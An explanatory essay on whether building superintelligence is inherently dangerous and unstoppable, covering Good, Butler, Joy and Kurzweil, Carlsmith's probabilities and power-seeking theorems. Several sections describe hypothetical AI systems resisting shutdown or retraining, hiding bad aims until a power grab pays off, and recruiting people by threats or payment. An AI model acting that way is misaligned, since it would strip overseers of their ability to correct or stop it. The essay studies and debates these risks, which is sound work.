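# Whether building AI smarter than its makers is inherently dangerous, and whether curiosity and competition make it unstoppable

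## What the argument claims and where it came from

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. No such system exists yet. Some people hold that building one would be suicidal, because its makers could not control something so much more capable than themselves. Others answer that the research will continue regardless, because scientists find it hard to leave a solvable problem alone and companies and states fear falling behind their rivals. A person can hold both positions, and one of the first people to think carefully about such machines eventually did.

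Irving John Good was a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do better again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The current term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

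Good's definition guarantees that the machine outperforms human designers, but not that each generation will improve on the last by as much as the one before. If each generation added half as much ability as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first step (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), and ability would level off. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his definition doesn't justify that certainty.

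In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary film-maker Barrat points out that people who quote Good's argument tend to leave out its opening sentence about survival. They also tend to leave out the proviso that the machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So even in 1965, when he was hopeful, Good did not take control for granted, and he expected the instructions to come from the machine.

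Good wrote a playful biographical note in the third person when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In the note, Good placed his sentence about survival in the Cold War and wrote that he "now suspects" the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

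This reversal is striking, but it is thin evidence. The note summarised Good's life, and only a few sentences of it are about ultraintelligent machines. Good used the verb "suspects", and the only reason he gave there was competition. He did not explain what had changed his mind about the machines themselves.

### Five claims that usually arrive together

Spelled out, the argument that people make today has five parts:

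1. Machines smarter than their makers are dangerous by their nature.
2. Researchers will pursue them anyway, out of curiosity.
3. Competition punishes whoever stops.
4. So someone will build them.
5. So restraint, meaning any deliberate slowing, limiting or stopping of development for safety, is pointless.

The claim that AI smarter than its makers is inherently dangerous is separate from the claim that curiosity and competition make it unstoppable, so evidence for either one does not support the other. Evidence that a system might escape control, for example, does not show whether anyone will build it.

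Curiosity and competition are separate motives, and either could operate without the other. A single laboratory serving a world government would have no rivals, but its researchers might still be curious. Two firms could race each other even if the people running them had no curiosity at all. Famous scientists have supported the curiosity claim, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. But curiosity does not pay for the equipment, and a curious person can often find another problem to work on.

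Competition is a stronger motive than curiosity, but it gives people less reason to build superintelligence the more certain the danger is. If superintelligence would destroy everyone, including its makers, a competitor who understood this would gain nothing by building it first and would have no reason to race. Claiming both that superintelligence is this dangerous and that competition makes it unstoppable therefore requires another assumption. It could be that competitors don't believe in the danger, that each thinks it alone can manage a superintelligence, or that every step before the last benefits whoever takes it. The third is the most troubling because it doesn't require anyone to be foolish. Each new model brings money or military advantage, and nobody knows which step would be fatal.

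Even if curiosity and competition are as strong as people say, they don't by themselves establish the inevitability claim, that superintelligence will be built whatever any person, company or state decides. Such a machine also has to be possible, the people who want it have to be able to get the means, and nobody can be in a position to block them. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist, argued in a passage that Roanoke College reproduces on a course page that nobody could block them, because a ban only ensures that somebody else will build it. He may be right, but that is a claim about enforcement, and evidence about motives can't establish it.

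The last step, from "someone will build it" to "restraint is pointless", is the weakest. Even if superintelligence is certain to come, people can still affect when it comes, who builds it and how carefully. Delay can be worthwhile even when the outcome is certain, as it is when medicine postpones death, and ten more years would matter a great deal if researchers used them to learn how to control superintelligence. Restraint could be worse than useless, however, if it let careless developers overtake careful ones. That concern is serious, and it doesn't depend on inevitability, because it applies even if the chance that anyone succeeds is only moderate.

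The inevitability claim is also self-reinforcing. It is a forecast of what people will do, and people who accept that restraint is pointless are less likely to attempt it. The number of people who believe the forecast is therefore part of the evidence for it.

### Earlier warnings, and a proposal to stop

The worry is about a century older than Good's paper. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler under the name "Cellarius". Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, applied the new theory of evolution to engines and clocks and concluded that people were making their own successors. Humanity would become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build the next generation. He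 noticed that people would lose this protection if machines learned to reproduce without help, which is roughly the ability that Good gave his machine.

Butler's remedy was "war to the death", in which people would destroy every machine at once. The letter is at least half a joke, but it has a good answer to the objection that stopping is impossible. Butler wrote that this objection proves that "the mischief is already done" and that servitude has begun. Modern writers offer inevitability as a reason to carry on, but Butler saw it as a symptom of that servitude. Today, "loss of control" means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. If competition truly prevents anyone from halting the development of AI, then people have lost control of something important before any machine has taken it from them.

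In the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) guessed that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*, but he did not explain how. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning Turing gave that year. Turing imagined keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that even then we would feel humbled as a species.

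Neither man asked in any practical way what stopping would involve, but Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, did. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) discussed genetics, nanotechnology (building with individual molecules) and robotics, whose products might copy themselves, so that one mistake could multiply. He thought that rising computing power made an intelligent robot possible by 2030. He had also read a passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil about how people might come to depend on machines. They would let machines make more decisions because the machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". This could happen without any machine rebelling or wanting power. The passage turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy called Kaczynski's acts murderous but thought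 his reasoning needed an answer.

Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He wrote that habit, desire, the economic system and "our competitive need to know" stood in the way, with no war driving the work as one had driven the development of the atomic bomb. The quoted phrase combines curiosity and competition in a single motive. Joy accepted the danger and both pressures but denied that the outcome was inevitable. He thought verifying that everyone had stopped would be a hard problem but "not an unsolvable" one, and he took heart from the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

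Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy within months in *Promise and Peril*. He agreed that the dangers were real, and said that he often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. But he rejected giving up whole fields. He argued that sick people would lose treatments, and that any person, company or nation that withdrew would commit "economic suicide". Nanotechnology in particular could not be stopped by closing one organisation, he said, because it came out of a trend towards smaller parts in thousands of unconnected projects. He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have the expertise.

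These arguments don't all apply equally well to AI. The one about sick people concerns whether stopping is desirable, not whether it is possible. The "economic suicide" argument assumes that the product enriches whoever holds it, which is in dispute if the product is a machine that nobody can control. Kurzweil also took comfort from computer viruses, since defences had kept the damage to less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers. But the people who wrote the viruses and the people who wrote the defences were about equally able, whereas a superintelligence would be more able than the people defending against it.

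Even so, Kurzweil thought some restraint was worthwhile. He supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. If engineers can keep to such a rule, competition does not make every possible and profitable technology inevitable. Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about how much to give up, and that question is somewhat hard to apply to AI. Further development of the general methods that make current systems useful may also lead to dangerous superintelligence, so it may be difficult to give up only superintelligence and keep AI that reads X-rays.

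### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Good predicted in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's frontier models fit that description. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers called parameters. These numbers start out random, so the network initially produces nonsense.

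Developers collect an enormous quantity of text, computer code and other material. They show the network a stretch of it, have it predict the next fragment, measure the error, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this trillions of times. Predicting the next line of a proof or a program well takes something like knowledge of mathematics or programming, and the network acquires it during training.

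A second stage works by trial and correction. The model attempts tasks such as answering questions, writing programs and operating a computer. People, other models or automatic checks score the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Turing sketched a similar method in 1951, in which a schoolmaster would press two keys on a machine, one standing for pleasure and the other for pain. Nobody writes the system's aims into it at either stage. Developers reward what they can measure and hope that the system has learned to pursue what they meant. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues aims that its makers did not intend.

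All this takes compute, the computing work used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb estimates the compute needed for the first stage by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of text fragments and then by six. A network of 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far beyond any personal computer and a heavy load even for a building full of specialised chips.

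Joy feared technologies that would require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials. Kurzweil's warning about work going underground applies most strongly to such technologies. Frontier AI, by contrast, has so far required industrial-scale facilities that are easy to spot, and few developers have built it. How long this lasts depends partly on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

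In the autumn of 2026, frontier models write and repair software, solve some mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve, and work for hours on computer tasks with little help. They also do a growing share of the research used to build their successors, though people still choose the main directions and often have to step in. This research matters because Good's argument depends on machines designing machines. The models are weaker at judging which questions are worth answering. None of them is a superintelligence, and forecasters differ by decades on when one might appear. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build his machine within the twentieth century, according to the extracts from his paper at organism.earth. His missed date is little evidence about whether such a machine is possible, but it is a reason to be cautious about current forecasts.

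### What "inherently" could mean

People who call superintelligence inherently dangerous may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another within a paragraph.

The boldest claim is that AI smarter than its makers would be dangerous under any design, because the danger comes from the gap in ability itself. The usual support is an analogy with nature. Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors, and who gave the example of South America's marsupials after northern mammals crossed the Panama isthmus. But Moravec's account of how robots would displace people was economic, and it depends on certain market rules. In his account, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live, though governments could use taxes to hold this off, perhaps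 for a long while. A single safe design would refute the claim that every design is dangerous, so an argument for that claim would have to cover machines that nobody has yet imagined.

A more modest claim is that superintelligence would be dangerous if developers built it with present methods, because they select behaviour that scores well and cannot yet tell what aims this has produced. This claim is about the state of engineering in 2026, so experiments can provide evidence about it and better methods could make it false. It supports a moratorium until someone can show that the methods are good enough, but a permanent ban would need the bolder claim that superintelligence is dangerous however it is built.

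The claim could also mean that the machines are dangerous only when people hurry or misuse them. This is close to Kurzweil's position and sounds like the mildest of the three readings, but whether it is mild in practice depends on competition. If rivals always hurry, a technology that would be safe if developed patiently never will be, and the outcome is as bad as if the danger were built in. Good's 1998 note fits this reading at least as well as the bolder one. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good blames international competition and people's lemming-like behavior, and does not claim that a docile machine is impossible.

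## How a system smarter than its makers could escape their control

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case that building superintelligence is suicidal, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep superintelligent machines safe, and Soares is its president. According to a review on the forum LessWrong, they argue that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. That claim is narrower than their title suggests, and narrower than the strongest sense of "inherently dangerous", in which no design could ever be safe.

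According to this argument, developers select a system's behaviour but cannot write goals into it, so it may end up with goals they did not intend. A system can reach most goals more easily if it stays in operation and has plenty of resources, which gives it a reason to resist anyone who might stop it. If it were far more capable than the people opposing it, it would defeat them, and nobody could then fix the mistake and try again.

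A system could escape its makers' control without hating anyone or feeling anything. Here, a system "wants" something if it reliably chooses actions that bring that thing about. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice. The background idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant system might have calculating the digits of pi as its only goal. Bostrom claims only that such a combination is possible, and how likely it is depends on where the system's goals come from.

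### Goals that nobody wrote

Many different aims could produce the same high-scoring behaviour in training, so the score doesn't show which aim a system has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left surviving descendants, but people evolved to want sweet food and sex, and once they had the technology, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

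The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the argument's conclusion, but his paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives two good small examples of the problem. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Others trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The tomato researchers had rewarded the wrong thing, whereas the chest researchers had rewarded the right thing and their agent still learned a different aim, which happened to coincide with the intended one during training. This second kind of error is harder to guard against because nothing looks wrong until conditions change.

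Thorstad accepts that errors like these will occur and that some will escape detection, but he objects to the jump from small errors to catastrophic ones. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. He thinks nobody has shown that training is likely to go that wrong. To illustrate, he used an old example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer quickly and it gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he described as far from the best, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

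GPT-4o's answer is good evidence against the literal-minded genie that doesn't understand what people meant, but much weaker evidence about motives. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that if programmers make a system that tries to lose at chess, it won't start trying to win as it gets cleverer, even after it learns what people mean by "good". A system with bad aims that understood its situation would also have a reason to answer just as GPT-4o did. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his argument, separates moral understanding from moral motivation and says that anyone who predicts catastrophe must argue that the motivation will be missing. That's a fair demand, but developers who want to release such a system should also have to argue that the motivation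 will be present, and a model's well-mannered answer isn't enough to show that.

Katja Grace, founder of the forecasting project AI Impacts, suggested in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that machines might learn human values about as well as they learn human faces. Image generators learned from examples to draw faces without leaving out features such as the nose. The usual reply is that a generator only has to produce a typical face, while a powerful system searching for whatever scores highest on its learned idea of "good" would look where that idea is most likely to be wrong. The comparison is therefore more reassuring about systems that imitate than about systems that search hard.

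A capable system also might not have aims in any strong sense. The central complaint of a *Book Review* in the newsletter Changing Lanes is that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. The reviewer later added that a report from the AI company Anthropic suggested AI might be starting to do so. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on this being inevitable. He expects people to build systems that make plans and carry them out because such systems are useful, though he leaves some room for the possibility that collections of narrow tools will do most of the work instead.

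### Different goals, same means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give a system the same intermediate aims. As the book's supplement puts it, drivers have many destinations, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow lists the aims Bostrom had in mind: surviving, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving one's technology and gaining more resources. A system has a reason to keep its present goals because it will stop working towards them if it acquires new ones. People correct an AI system by shutting it down or retraining it, and a system with the first two aims would have a reason to prevent both.

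Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that this argument wrongly attributes human instincts to machines. People seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, and intelligence alone doesn't produce the urge. In an online debate that year, Russell replied that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to protect itself even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun answered that a designer would have to be remarkably stupid to leave safeguards out of a very powerful machine's objective. He may well be right that designers would try to include them, but his answer assumes that they can install the safeguards they intend. Present training methods can only reward behaviour that looks like the intended safeguard, so the dispute depends on whether training can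 instil the safeguard itself.

More careful critics accept that power is useful but deny that machines would go to extremes to get it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third implies a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, Gallow says being a billionaire would be useful to him, but he isn't trying to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that states seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about the welfare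 of people elsewhere.

The bank example works because Thorstad already has decent values, which the machine might not have. The billionaire example works because getting rich is slow and uncertain for Gallow, and it might not be for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so saying the costs would be low already assumes something about the agent's desires. He's right about some costs, but delay and the risk of failure are bad for nearly any goal, and both shrink as ability grows.

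Gallow's best example is a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind would only slow it down. If that's right, a system's reason to seek power depends on how long and open-ended its goal is, and a system that does short, bounded jobs has little reason to seek world domination. This is reassuring about some uses of AI, but less so about the systems that developers are working hardest on, which take on longer and longer tasks.

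Even the items on Bostrom's list that look obvious are in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that a rational agent does not need to preserve its goals, but Gallow thinks Bostrom was right about goal preservation.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

This argument depends on the word "most" in the claim that "most goals favour survival". In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make that word precise. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model with a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

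Suppose a robot is at a fork where one path leads to permanent shutdown and the other to a workshop with three benches, any one of which it can settle at forever. The robot is patient, so only the final place matters, and the four possible places carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. A bench gets the top reward in 18 of the 24 possible orders, so avoiding shutdown is the best policy in three quarters of them, even though the calculation doesn't assume any fear of death. With 99 benches, the figure would be 99%.

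Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Take any assignment of rewards and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. If one action leads to a set of outcomes that contains a copy of the outcomes available through another, then (under some further conditions on the environment) at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. They also defined a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

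POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can't affect. γ measures the agent's patience. When it is near 1, later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite for very patient agents, and E is the average over reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. Free choice among the three benches has a power of 3/4, because the largest of three such numbers averages 3/4.

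The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. Patient players that act optimally tend to avoid dying immediately, even though most possible reward functions look nothing like the game's real score.

The proofs by Turner and colleagues cover optimal policies in finite models, and real systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other kinds of decision-makers, as long as changing a setting can redirect them from one outcome to another. A larger gap is that Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

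Thorstad's most effective challenge replaces the robot's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the robot can move around in but never leave. With ten dream states and three benches, the top reward lands in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13. The reasoning that predicted the robot would avoid shutdown now predicts that it will enter Dreamland and stay there. If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to fix. If it's wrong, because a clever system would notice that the dream states are all much alike, then counting states was never a good guide to behaviour, and the original three-quarters figure is doubtful too.

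A defender of the theorems can say that the real-world options power opens up are not copies of each other. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that an agent can bring about far more outcomes if it gains power, which seems true. But whether those outcomes differ in ways that matter depends on the system's goals, and the theorems were supposed to apply even when we don't know those goals.

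Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much from shuffled rewards about a deliberately trained system. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. One could swap those two values on paper, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of shuffles that favour crime, but neither change would make him more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues anticipated this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

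Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns her desires at random over all the ways the world could turn out. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, she leans towards those that leave less to chance. The effect is modest. In his three-act example, she chooses the acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. When she makes several choices in sequence, she also leans towards keeping her desires and having more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

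The results about one-off choices don't weaken Bostrom's argument much, because instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later choices, and a one-off choice isn't followed by any. The tendency to favour having more choices later is closer to what Turner and colleagues found. But Gallow denies that having more choices is the same as having power over people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might even reduce an AI's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

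The theorems show that a tendency to avoid shutdown can come from the structure of a task, so the worry doesn't rest entirely on anthropomorphism. They don't give the probability that any particular system will behave this way. A more direct reason to worry is that developers who reward a system for finishing long jobs also reward whatever prevents interruptions. Experiments can test this claim about training.

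### Whether people would lose

Russell calls the next part of the argument the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide.

Carlsmith discusses the same comparison with chimpanzees and finds it suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human dominance may owe a lot to accumulated culture. Apes also didn't steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. Grace makes the point about culture too, and adds that large companies haven't taken over, even though they are already far more capable than any individual and have goals that don't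 match humanity's. Carlsmith's report has a partial reply: companies consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them. Neither restraint would apply to a company made up entirely of AI systems.

Intelligence alone can't move objects, but an AI system could get people to help it. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski mocked the idea that intelligence guarantees victory. He argued that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, couldn't have made an unwilling cat get into its carrier, and that emus defeated Australian soldiers armed with machine guns in the 1930s. But Hawking could have asked someone to help with the cat. Carlsmith writes that an AI system could get human help by paying people, persuading them, making them promises or threatening them. Copies of a system could also coordinate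 better than human groups do, and computer chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons fire. Carlsmith also notes limits, such as the time that laboratory work and physical experiments take. Some routes to power are peaceful, and a system could gain a great deal of influence just by selling things that people want.

The most serious objection to this step applies even if AI is highly capable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world. People decide how much power to hand over, and they can limit it with restricted access, audits and monitoring even when they can't see the system's goals. If people do this consistently, the contest that Yudkowsky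 and Soares expect them to lose might never take place. That condition is optimistic, because the more useful a system is, the more its owners gain by giving it access, and Carlsmith expects the less responsible owners to do so first and put pressure on the rest.

### No second try

Engineers normally learn from failure. When a bridge collapses, investigators work out why, and the next bridge is better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can't learn this way with superintelligence. Researchers can only experiment safely on systems too weak to overpower them, but eventually they must rely on what they learned when they run one that is strong enough to do so. If their methods fail then, no one will be able to investigate the failure and try again.

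Narayanan and Kapoor expect earlier tests to catch the problem. They argue that a system will have to perform well at less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail. This objection is decisive against that sort of system. Carlsmith describes a more worrying sort, which has long-term aims and understands its position. It may have good reason to behave well before release and long afterwards, until an open grab for power is worth the risk of detection. Until then, it would behave as well in small matters as a safe system.

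Carlsmith expects warning shots and doesn't think people will get only one try. He can imagine increasingly severe failures, in which AI systems steal money or seize infrastructure and people contain them each time. Those failures could lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans. He notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a large, perhaps harmful, reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. This kind of correction could break down if the failures stay hidden, if AI systems automate AI research and capability rises too fast for anyone to react, or if safe methods put careful developers too far behind.

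Whether there is a second try depends mostly on speed and detection, and neither is a fixed property of superintelligence. In *More Was Possible*, an unfriendly review of the book, Collier says the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. The premise that a system would change suddenly from "too weak to win" to "too strong to stop" needs more support than almost any other.

### Six probabilities

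Carlsmith's report is useful because he gives a probability for each step of his argument. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how power would affect those plans. Such systems need not be superintelligent. Each probability in the table assumes that the rows above it are true.

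| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
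| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 5.1% |

The two middle estimates, both 40%, matter most. For the row on difficulty, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to make a system whose goals were right in every possible situation. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and he thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. For the row on disempowerment, he noted that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is very far from the end of human control.

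Doubling both of those estimates to 80% raises the result from about 5% to about 21%, and halving them to 20% lowers it to 1.3%. Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has nearly settled the first two rows might give each 95%, which raises the original 5% to about 9%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%. The 5% is a rough judgment, and he called his estimates unstable from the start.

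Multiplying the probabilities also has problems, several of which Carlsmith pointed out himself. People may set the later numbers too low because it's hard to fully imagine that all the earlier steps have already happened. People also dislike giving very high probabilities, so every extra step lowers the result. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and six at 80% give 26%, although "90% likely" and "80% likely" feel about the same to most people. Finally, a catastrophe could happen without one of the steps, so the product is a lower bound if the individual numbers are right.

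*Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* objects that the structure of Carlsmith's argument treats safety as the default, and cites a similar worry from Soares. One could instead list the things that have to go right. If survival required six successes, each with a 90% chance, multiplying those chances would imply a 47% chance of disaster. Carlsmith tried rewording his steps in positive terms, and also cutting them to three, and got about 5% each time. But he admitted that he was used to the six-step version by then, so this wasn't much of an independent check. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought 5% was far too low, since it means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070.

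Yudkowsky and Soares are confident in the other direction, but many reviewers who share their worry are less certain. The LessWrong reviewer would add "probably" before "dies" in the book's title. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, published in *The Guardian*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but granted that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

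The philosopher William MacAskill considers the risk high but not extreme, between 1% and 40%, and wants to try many protections at once. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends the book by arguing that it's hard to be more than 90% confident that everything needed for a good outcome will hold, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin if everyone races to build superintelligence. MacAskill answered, correctly, that a 10% chance of ruin is not what the book argues for. But a 10% chance is still far higher than anyone would accept from a power station or an aircraft, so the case for great caution can survive even if the book's title is wrong.

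## Whether the danger lies in the technology or in how it is built

Carlsmith's probabilities, and most of the argument behind them, concern machines that make plans and pursue goals. If somebody could build a superintelligence that did neither, or one that reliably deferred to people, the danger would depend on which machine people chose to build. The claim that superintelligence is inherently dangerous would then be false in its strongest sense, although the machines companies are building might still be very dangerous.

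A design has to be safe, someone has to be able to build it before others build a dangerous one, and it has to be useful enough that people don't build the dangerous one anyway. Researchers have made four main proposals. None clearly passes all three tests yet, and they fall short on different ones.

### An AI that explains but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on neural networks. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) locate much of the danger in agency, the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that lacks agency. One part of the system generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to give each answer a probability. If a doctor asked whether a drug would shrink a tumour, the system would weigh the theories that fit the evidence and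 might put the chance at 30%, but nothing in its training would give it a reason to make the drug succeed.

An AI that only makes forecasts could still influence events, because a forecast that a candidate will win may help her win. If training rewarded it for accuracy, it might learn to favour forecasts that make themselves true. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose using a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, and asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. They expect more compute to make this system safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to its training problem. By contrast, they cite evidence that more compute can make current systems more likely to deceive.

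This is a research plan, so it is not yet evidence that anyone can build such a system at the level of superintelligence. The argument about a single best solution is strongest for training that reaches that solution, and real training stops short of it. Bengio and colleagues take this seriously and discuss how agency might emerge by accident.

I think the harder problem is what people would do with a Scientist AI that worked, because the design can remove the machine's own reasons to seek power but not its owner's. The owner could ask it which of a thousand actions would be most likely to make money, carry out the top answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could run that loop without a person, and the program and the Scientist AI together would be an agent.

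A Scientist AI is less useful than an agent because somebody else has to do the work. Bengio and colleagues reply that it could help people design experiments and could also serve as a guardrail for agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability was above a chosen limit. The limit would have to be very low for agents that take many actions. If it were one in a million, and agents took a million independent actions that each had exactly that probability of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action would be about 63%. The guardrail would therefore have to estimate tiny probabilities accurately, and it would probably block many harmless actions.

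### An AI that is unsure what people want

Russell would keep the agent but change its goal. His machine aims to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and treats people's behaviour as evidence about them. If someone reaches for the off switch, the machine infers that it was probably about to do something they wouldn't like, so it has a reason to let them switch it off.

Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine lets the owner decide, and the owner approves good plans and blocks bad ones, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the machine does better by deferring, even without a separate rule requiring it to obey.

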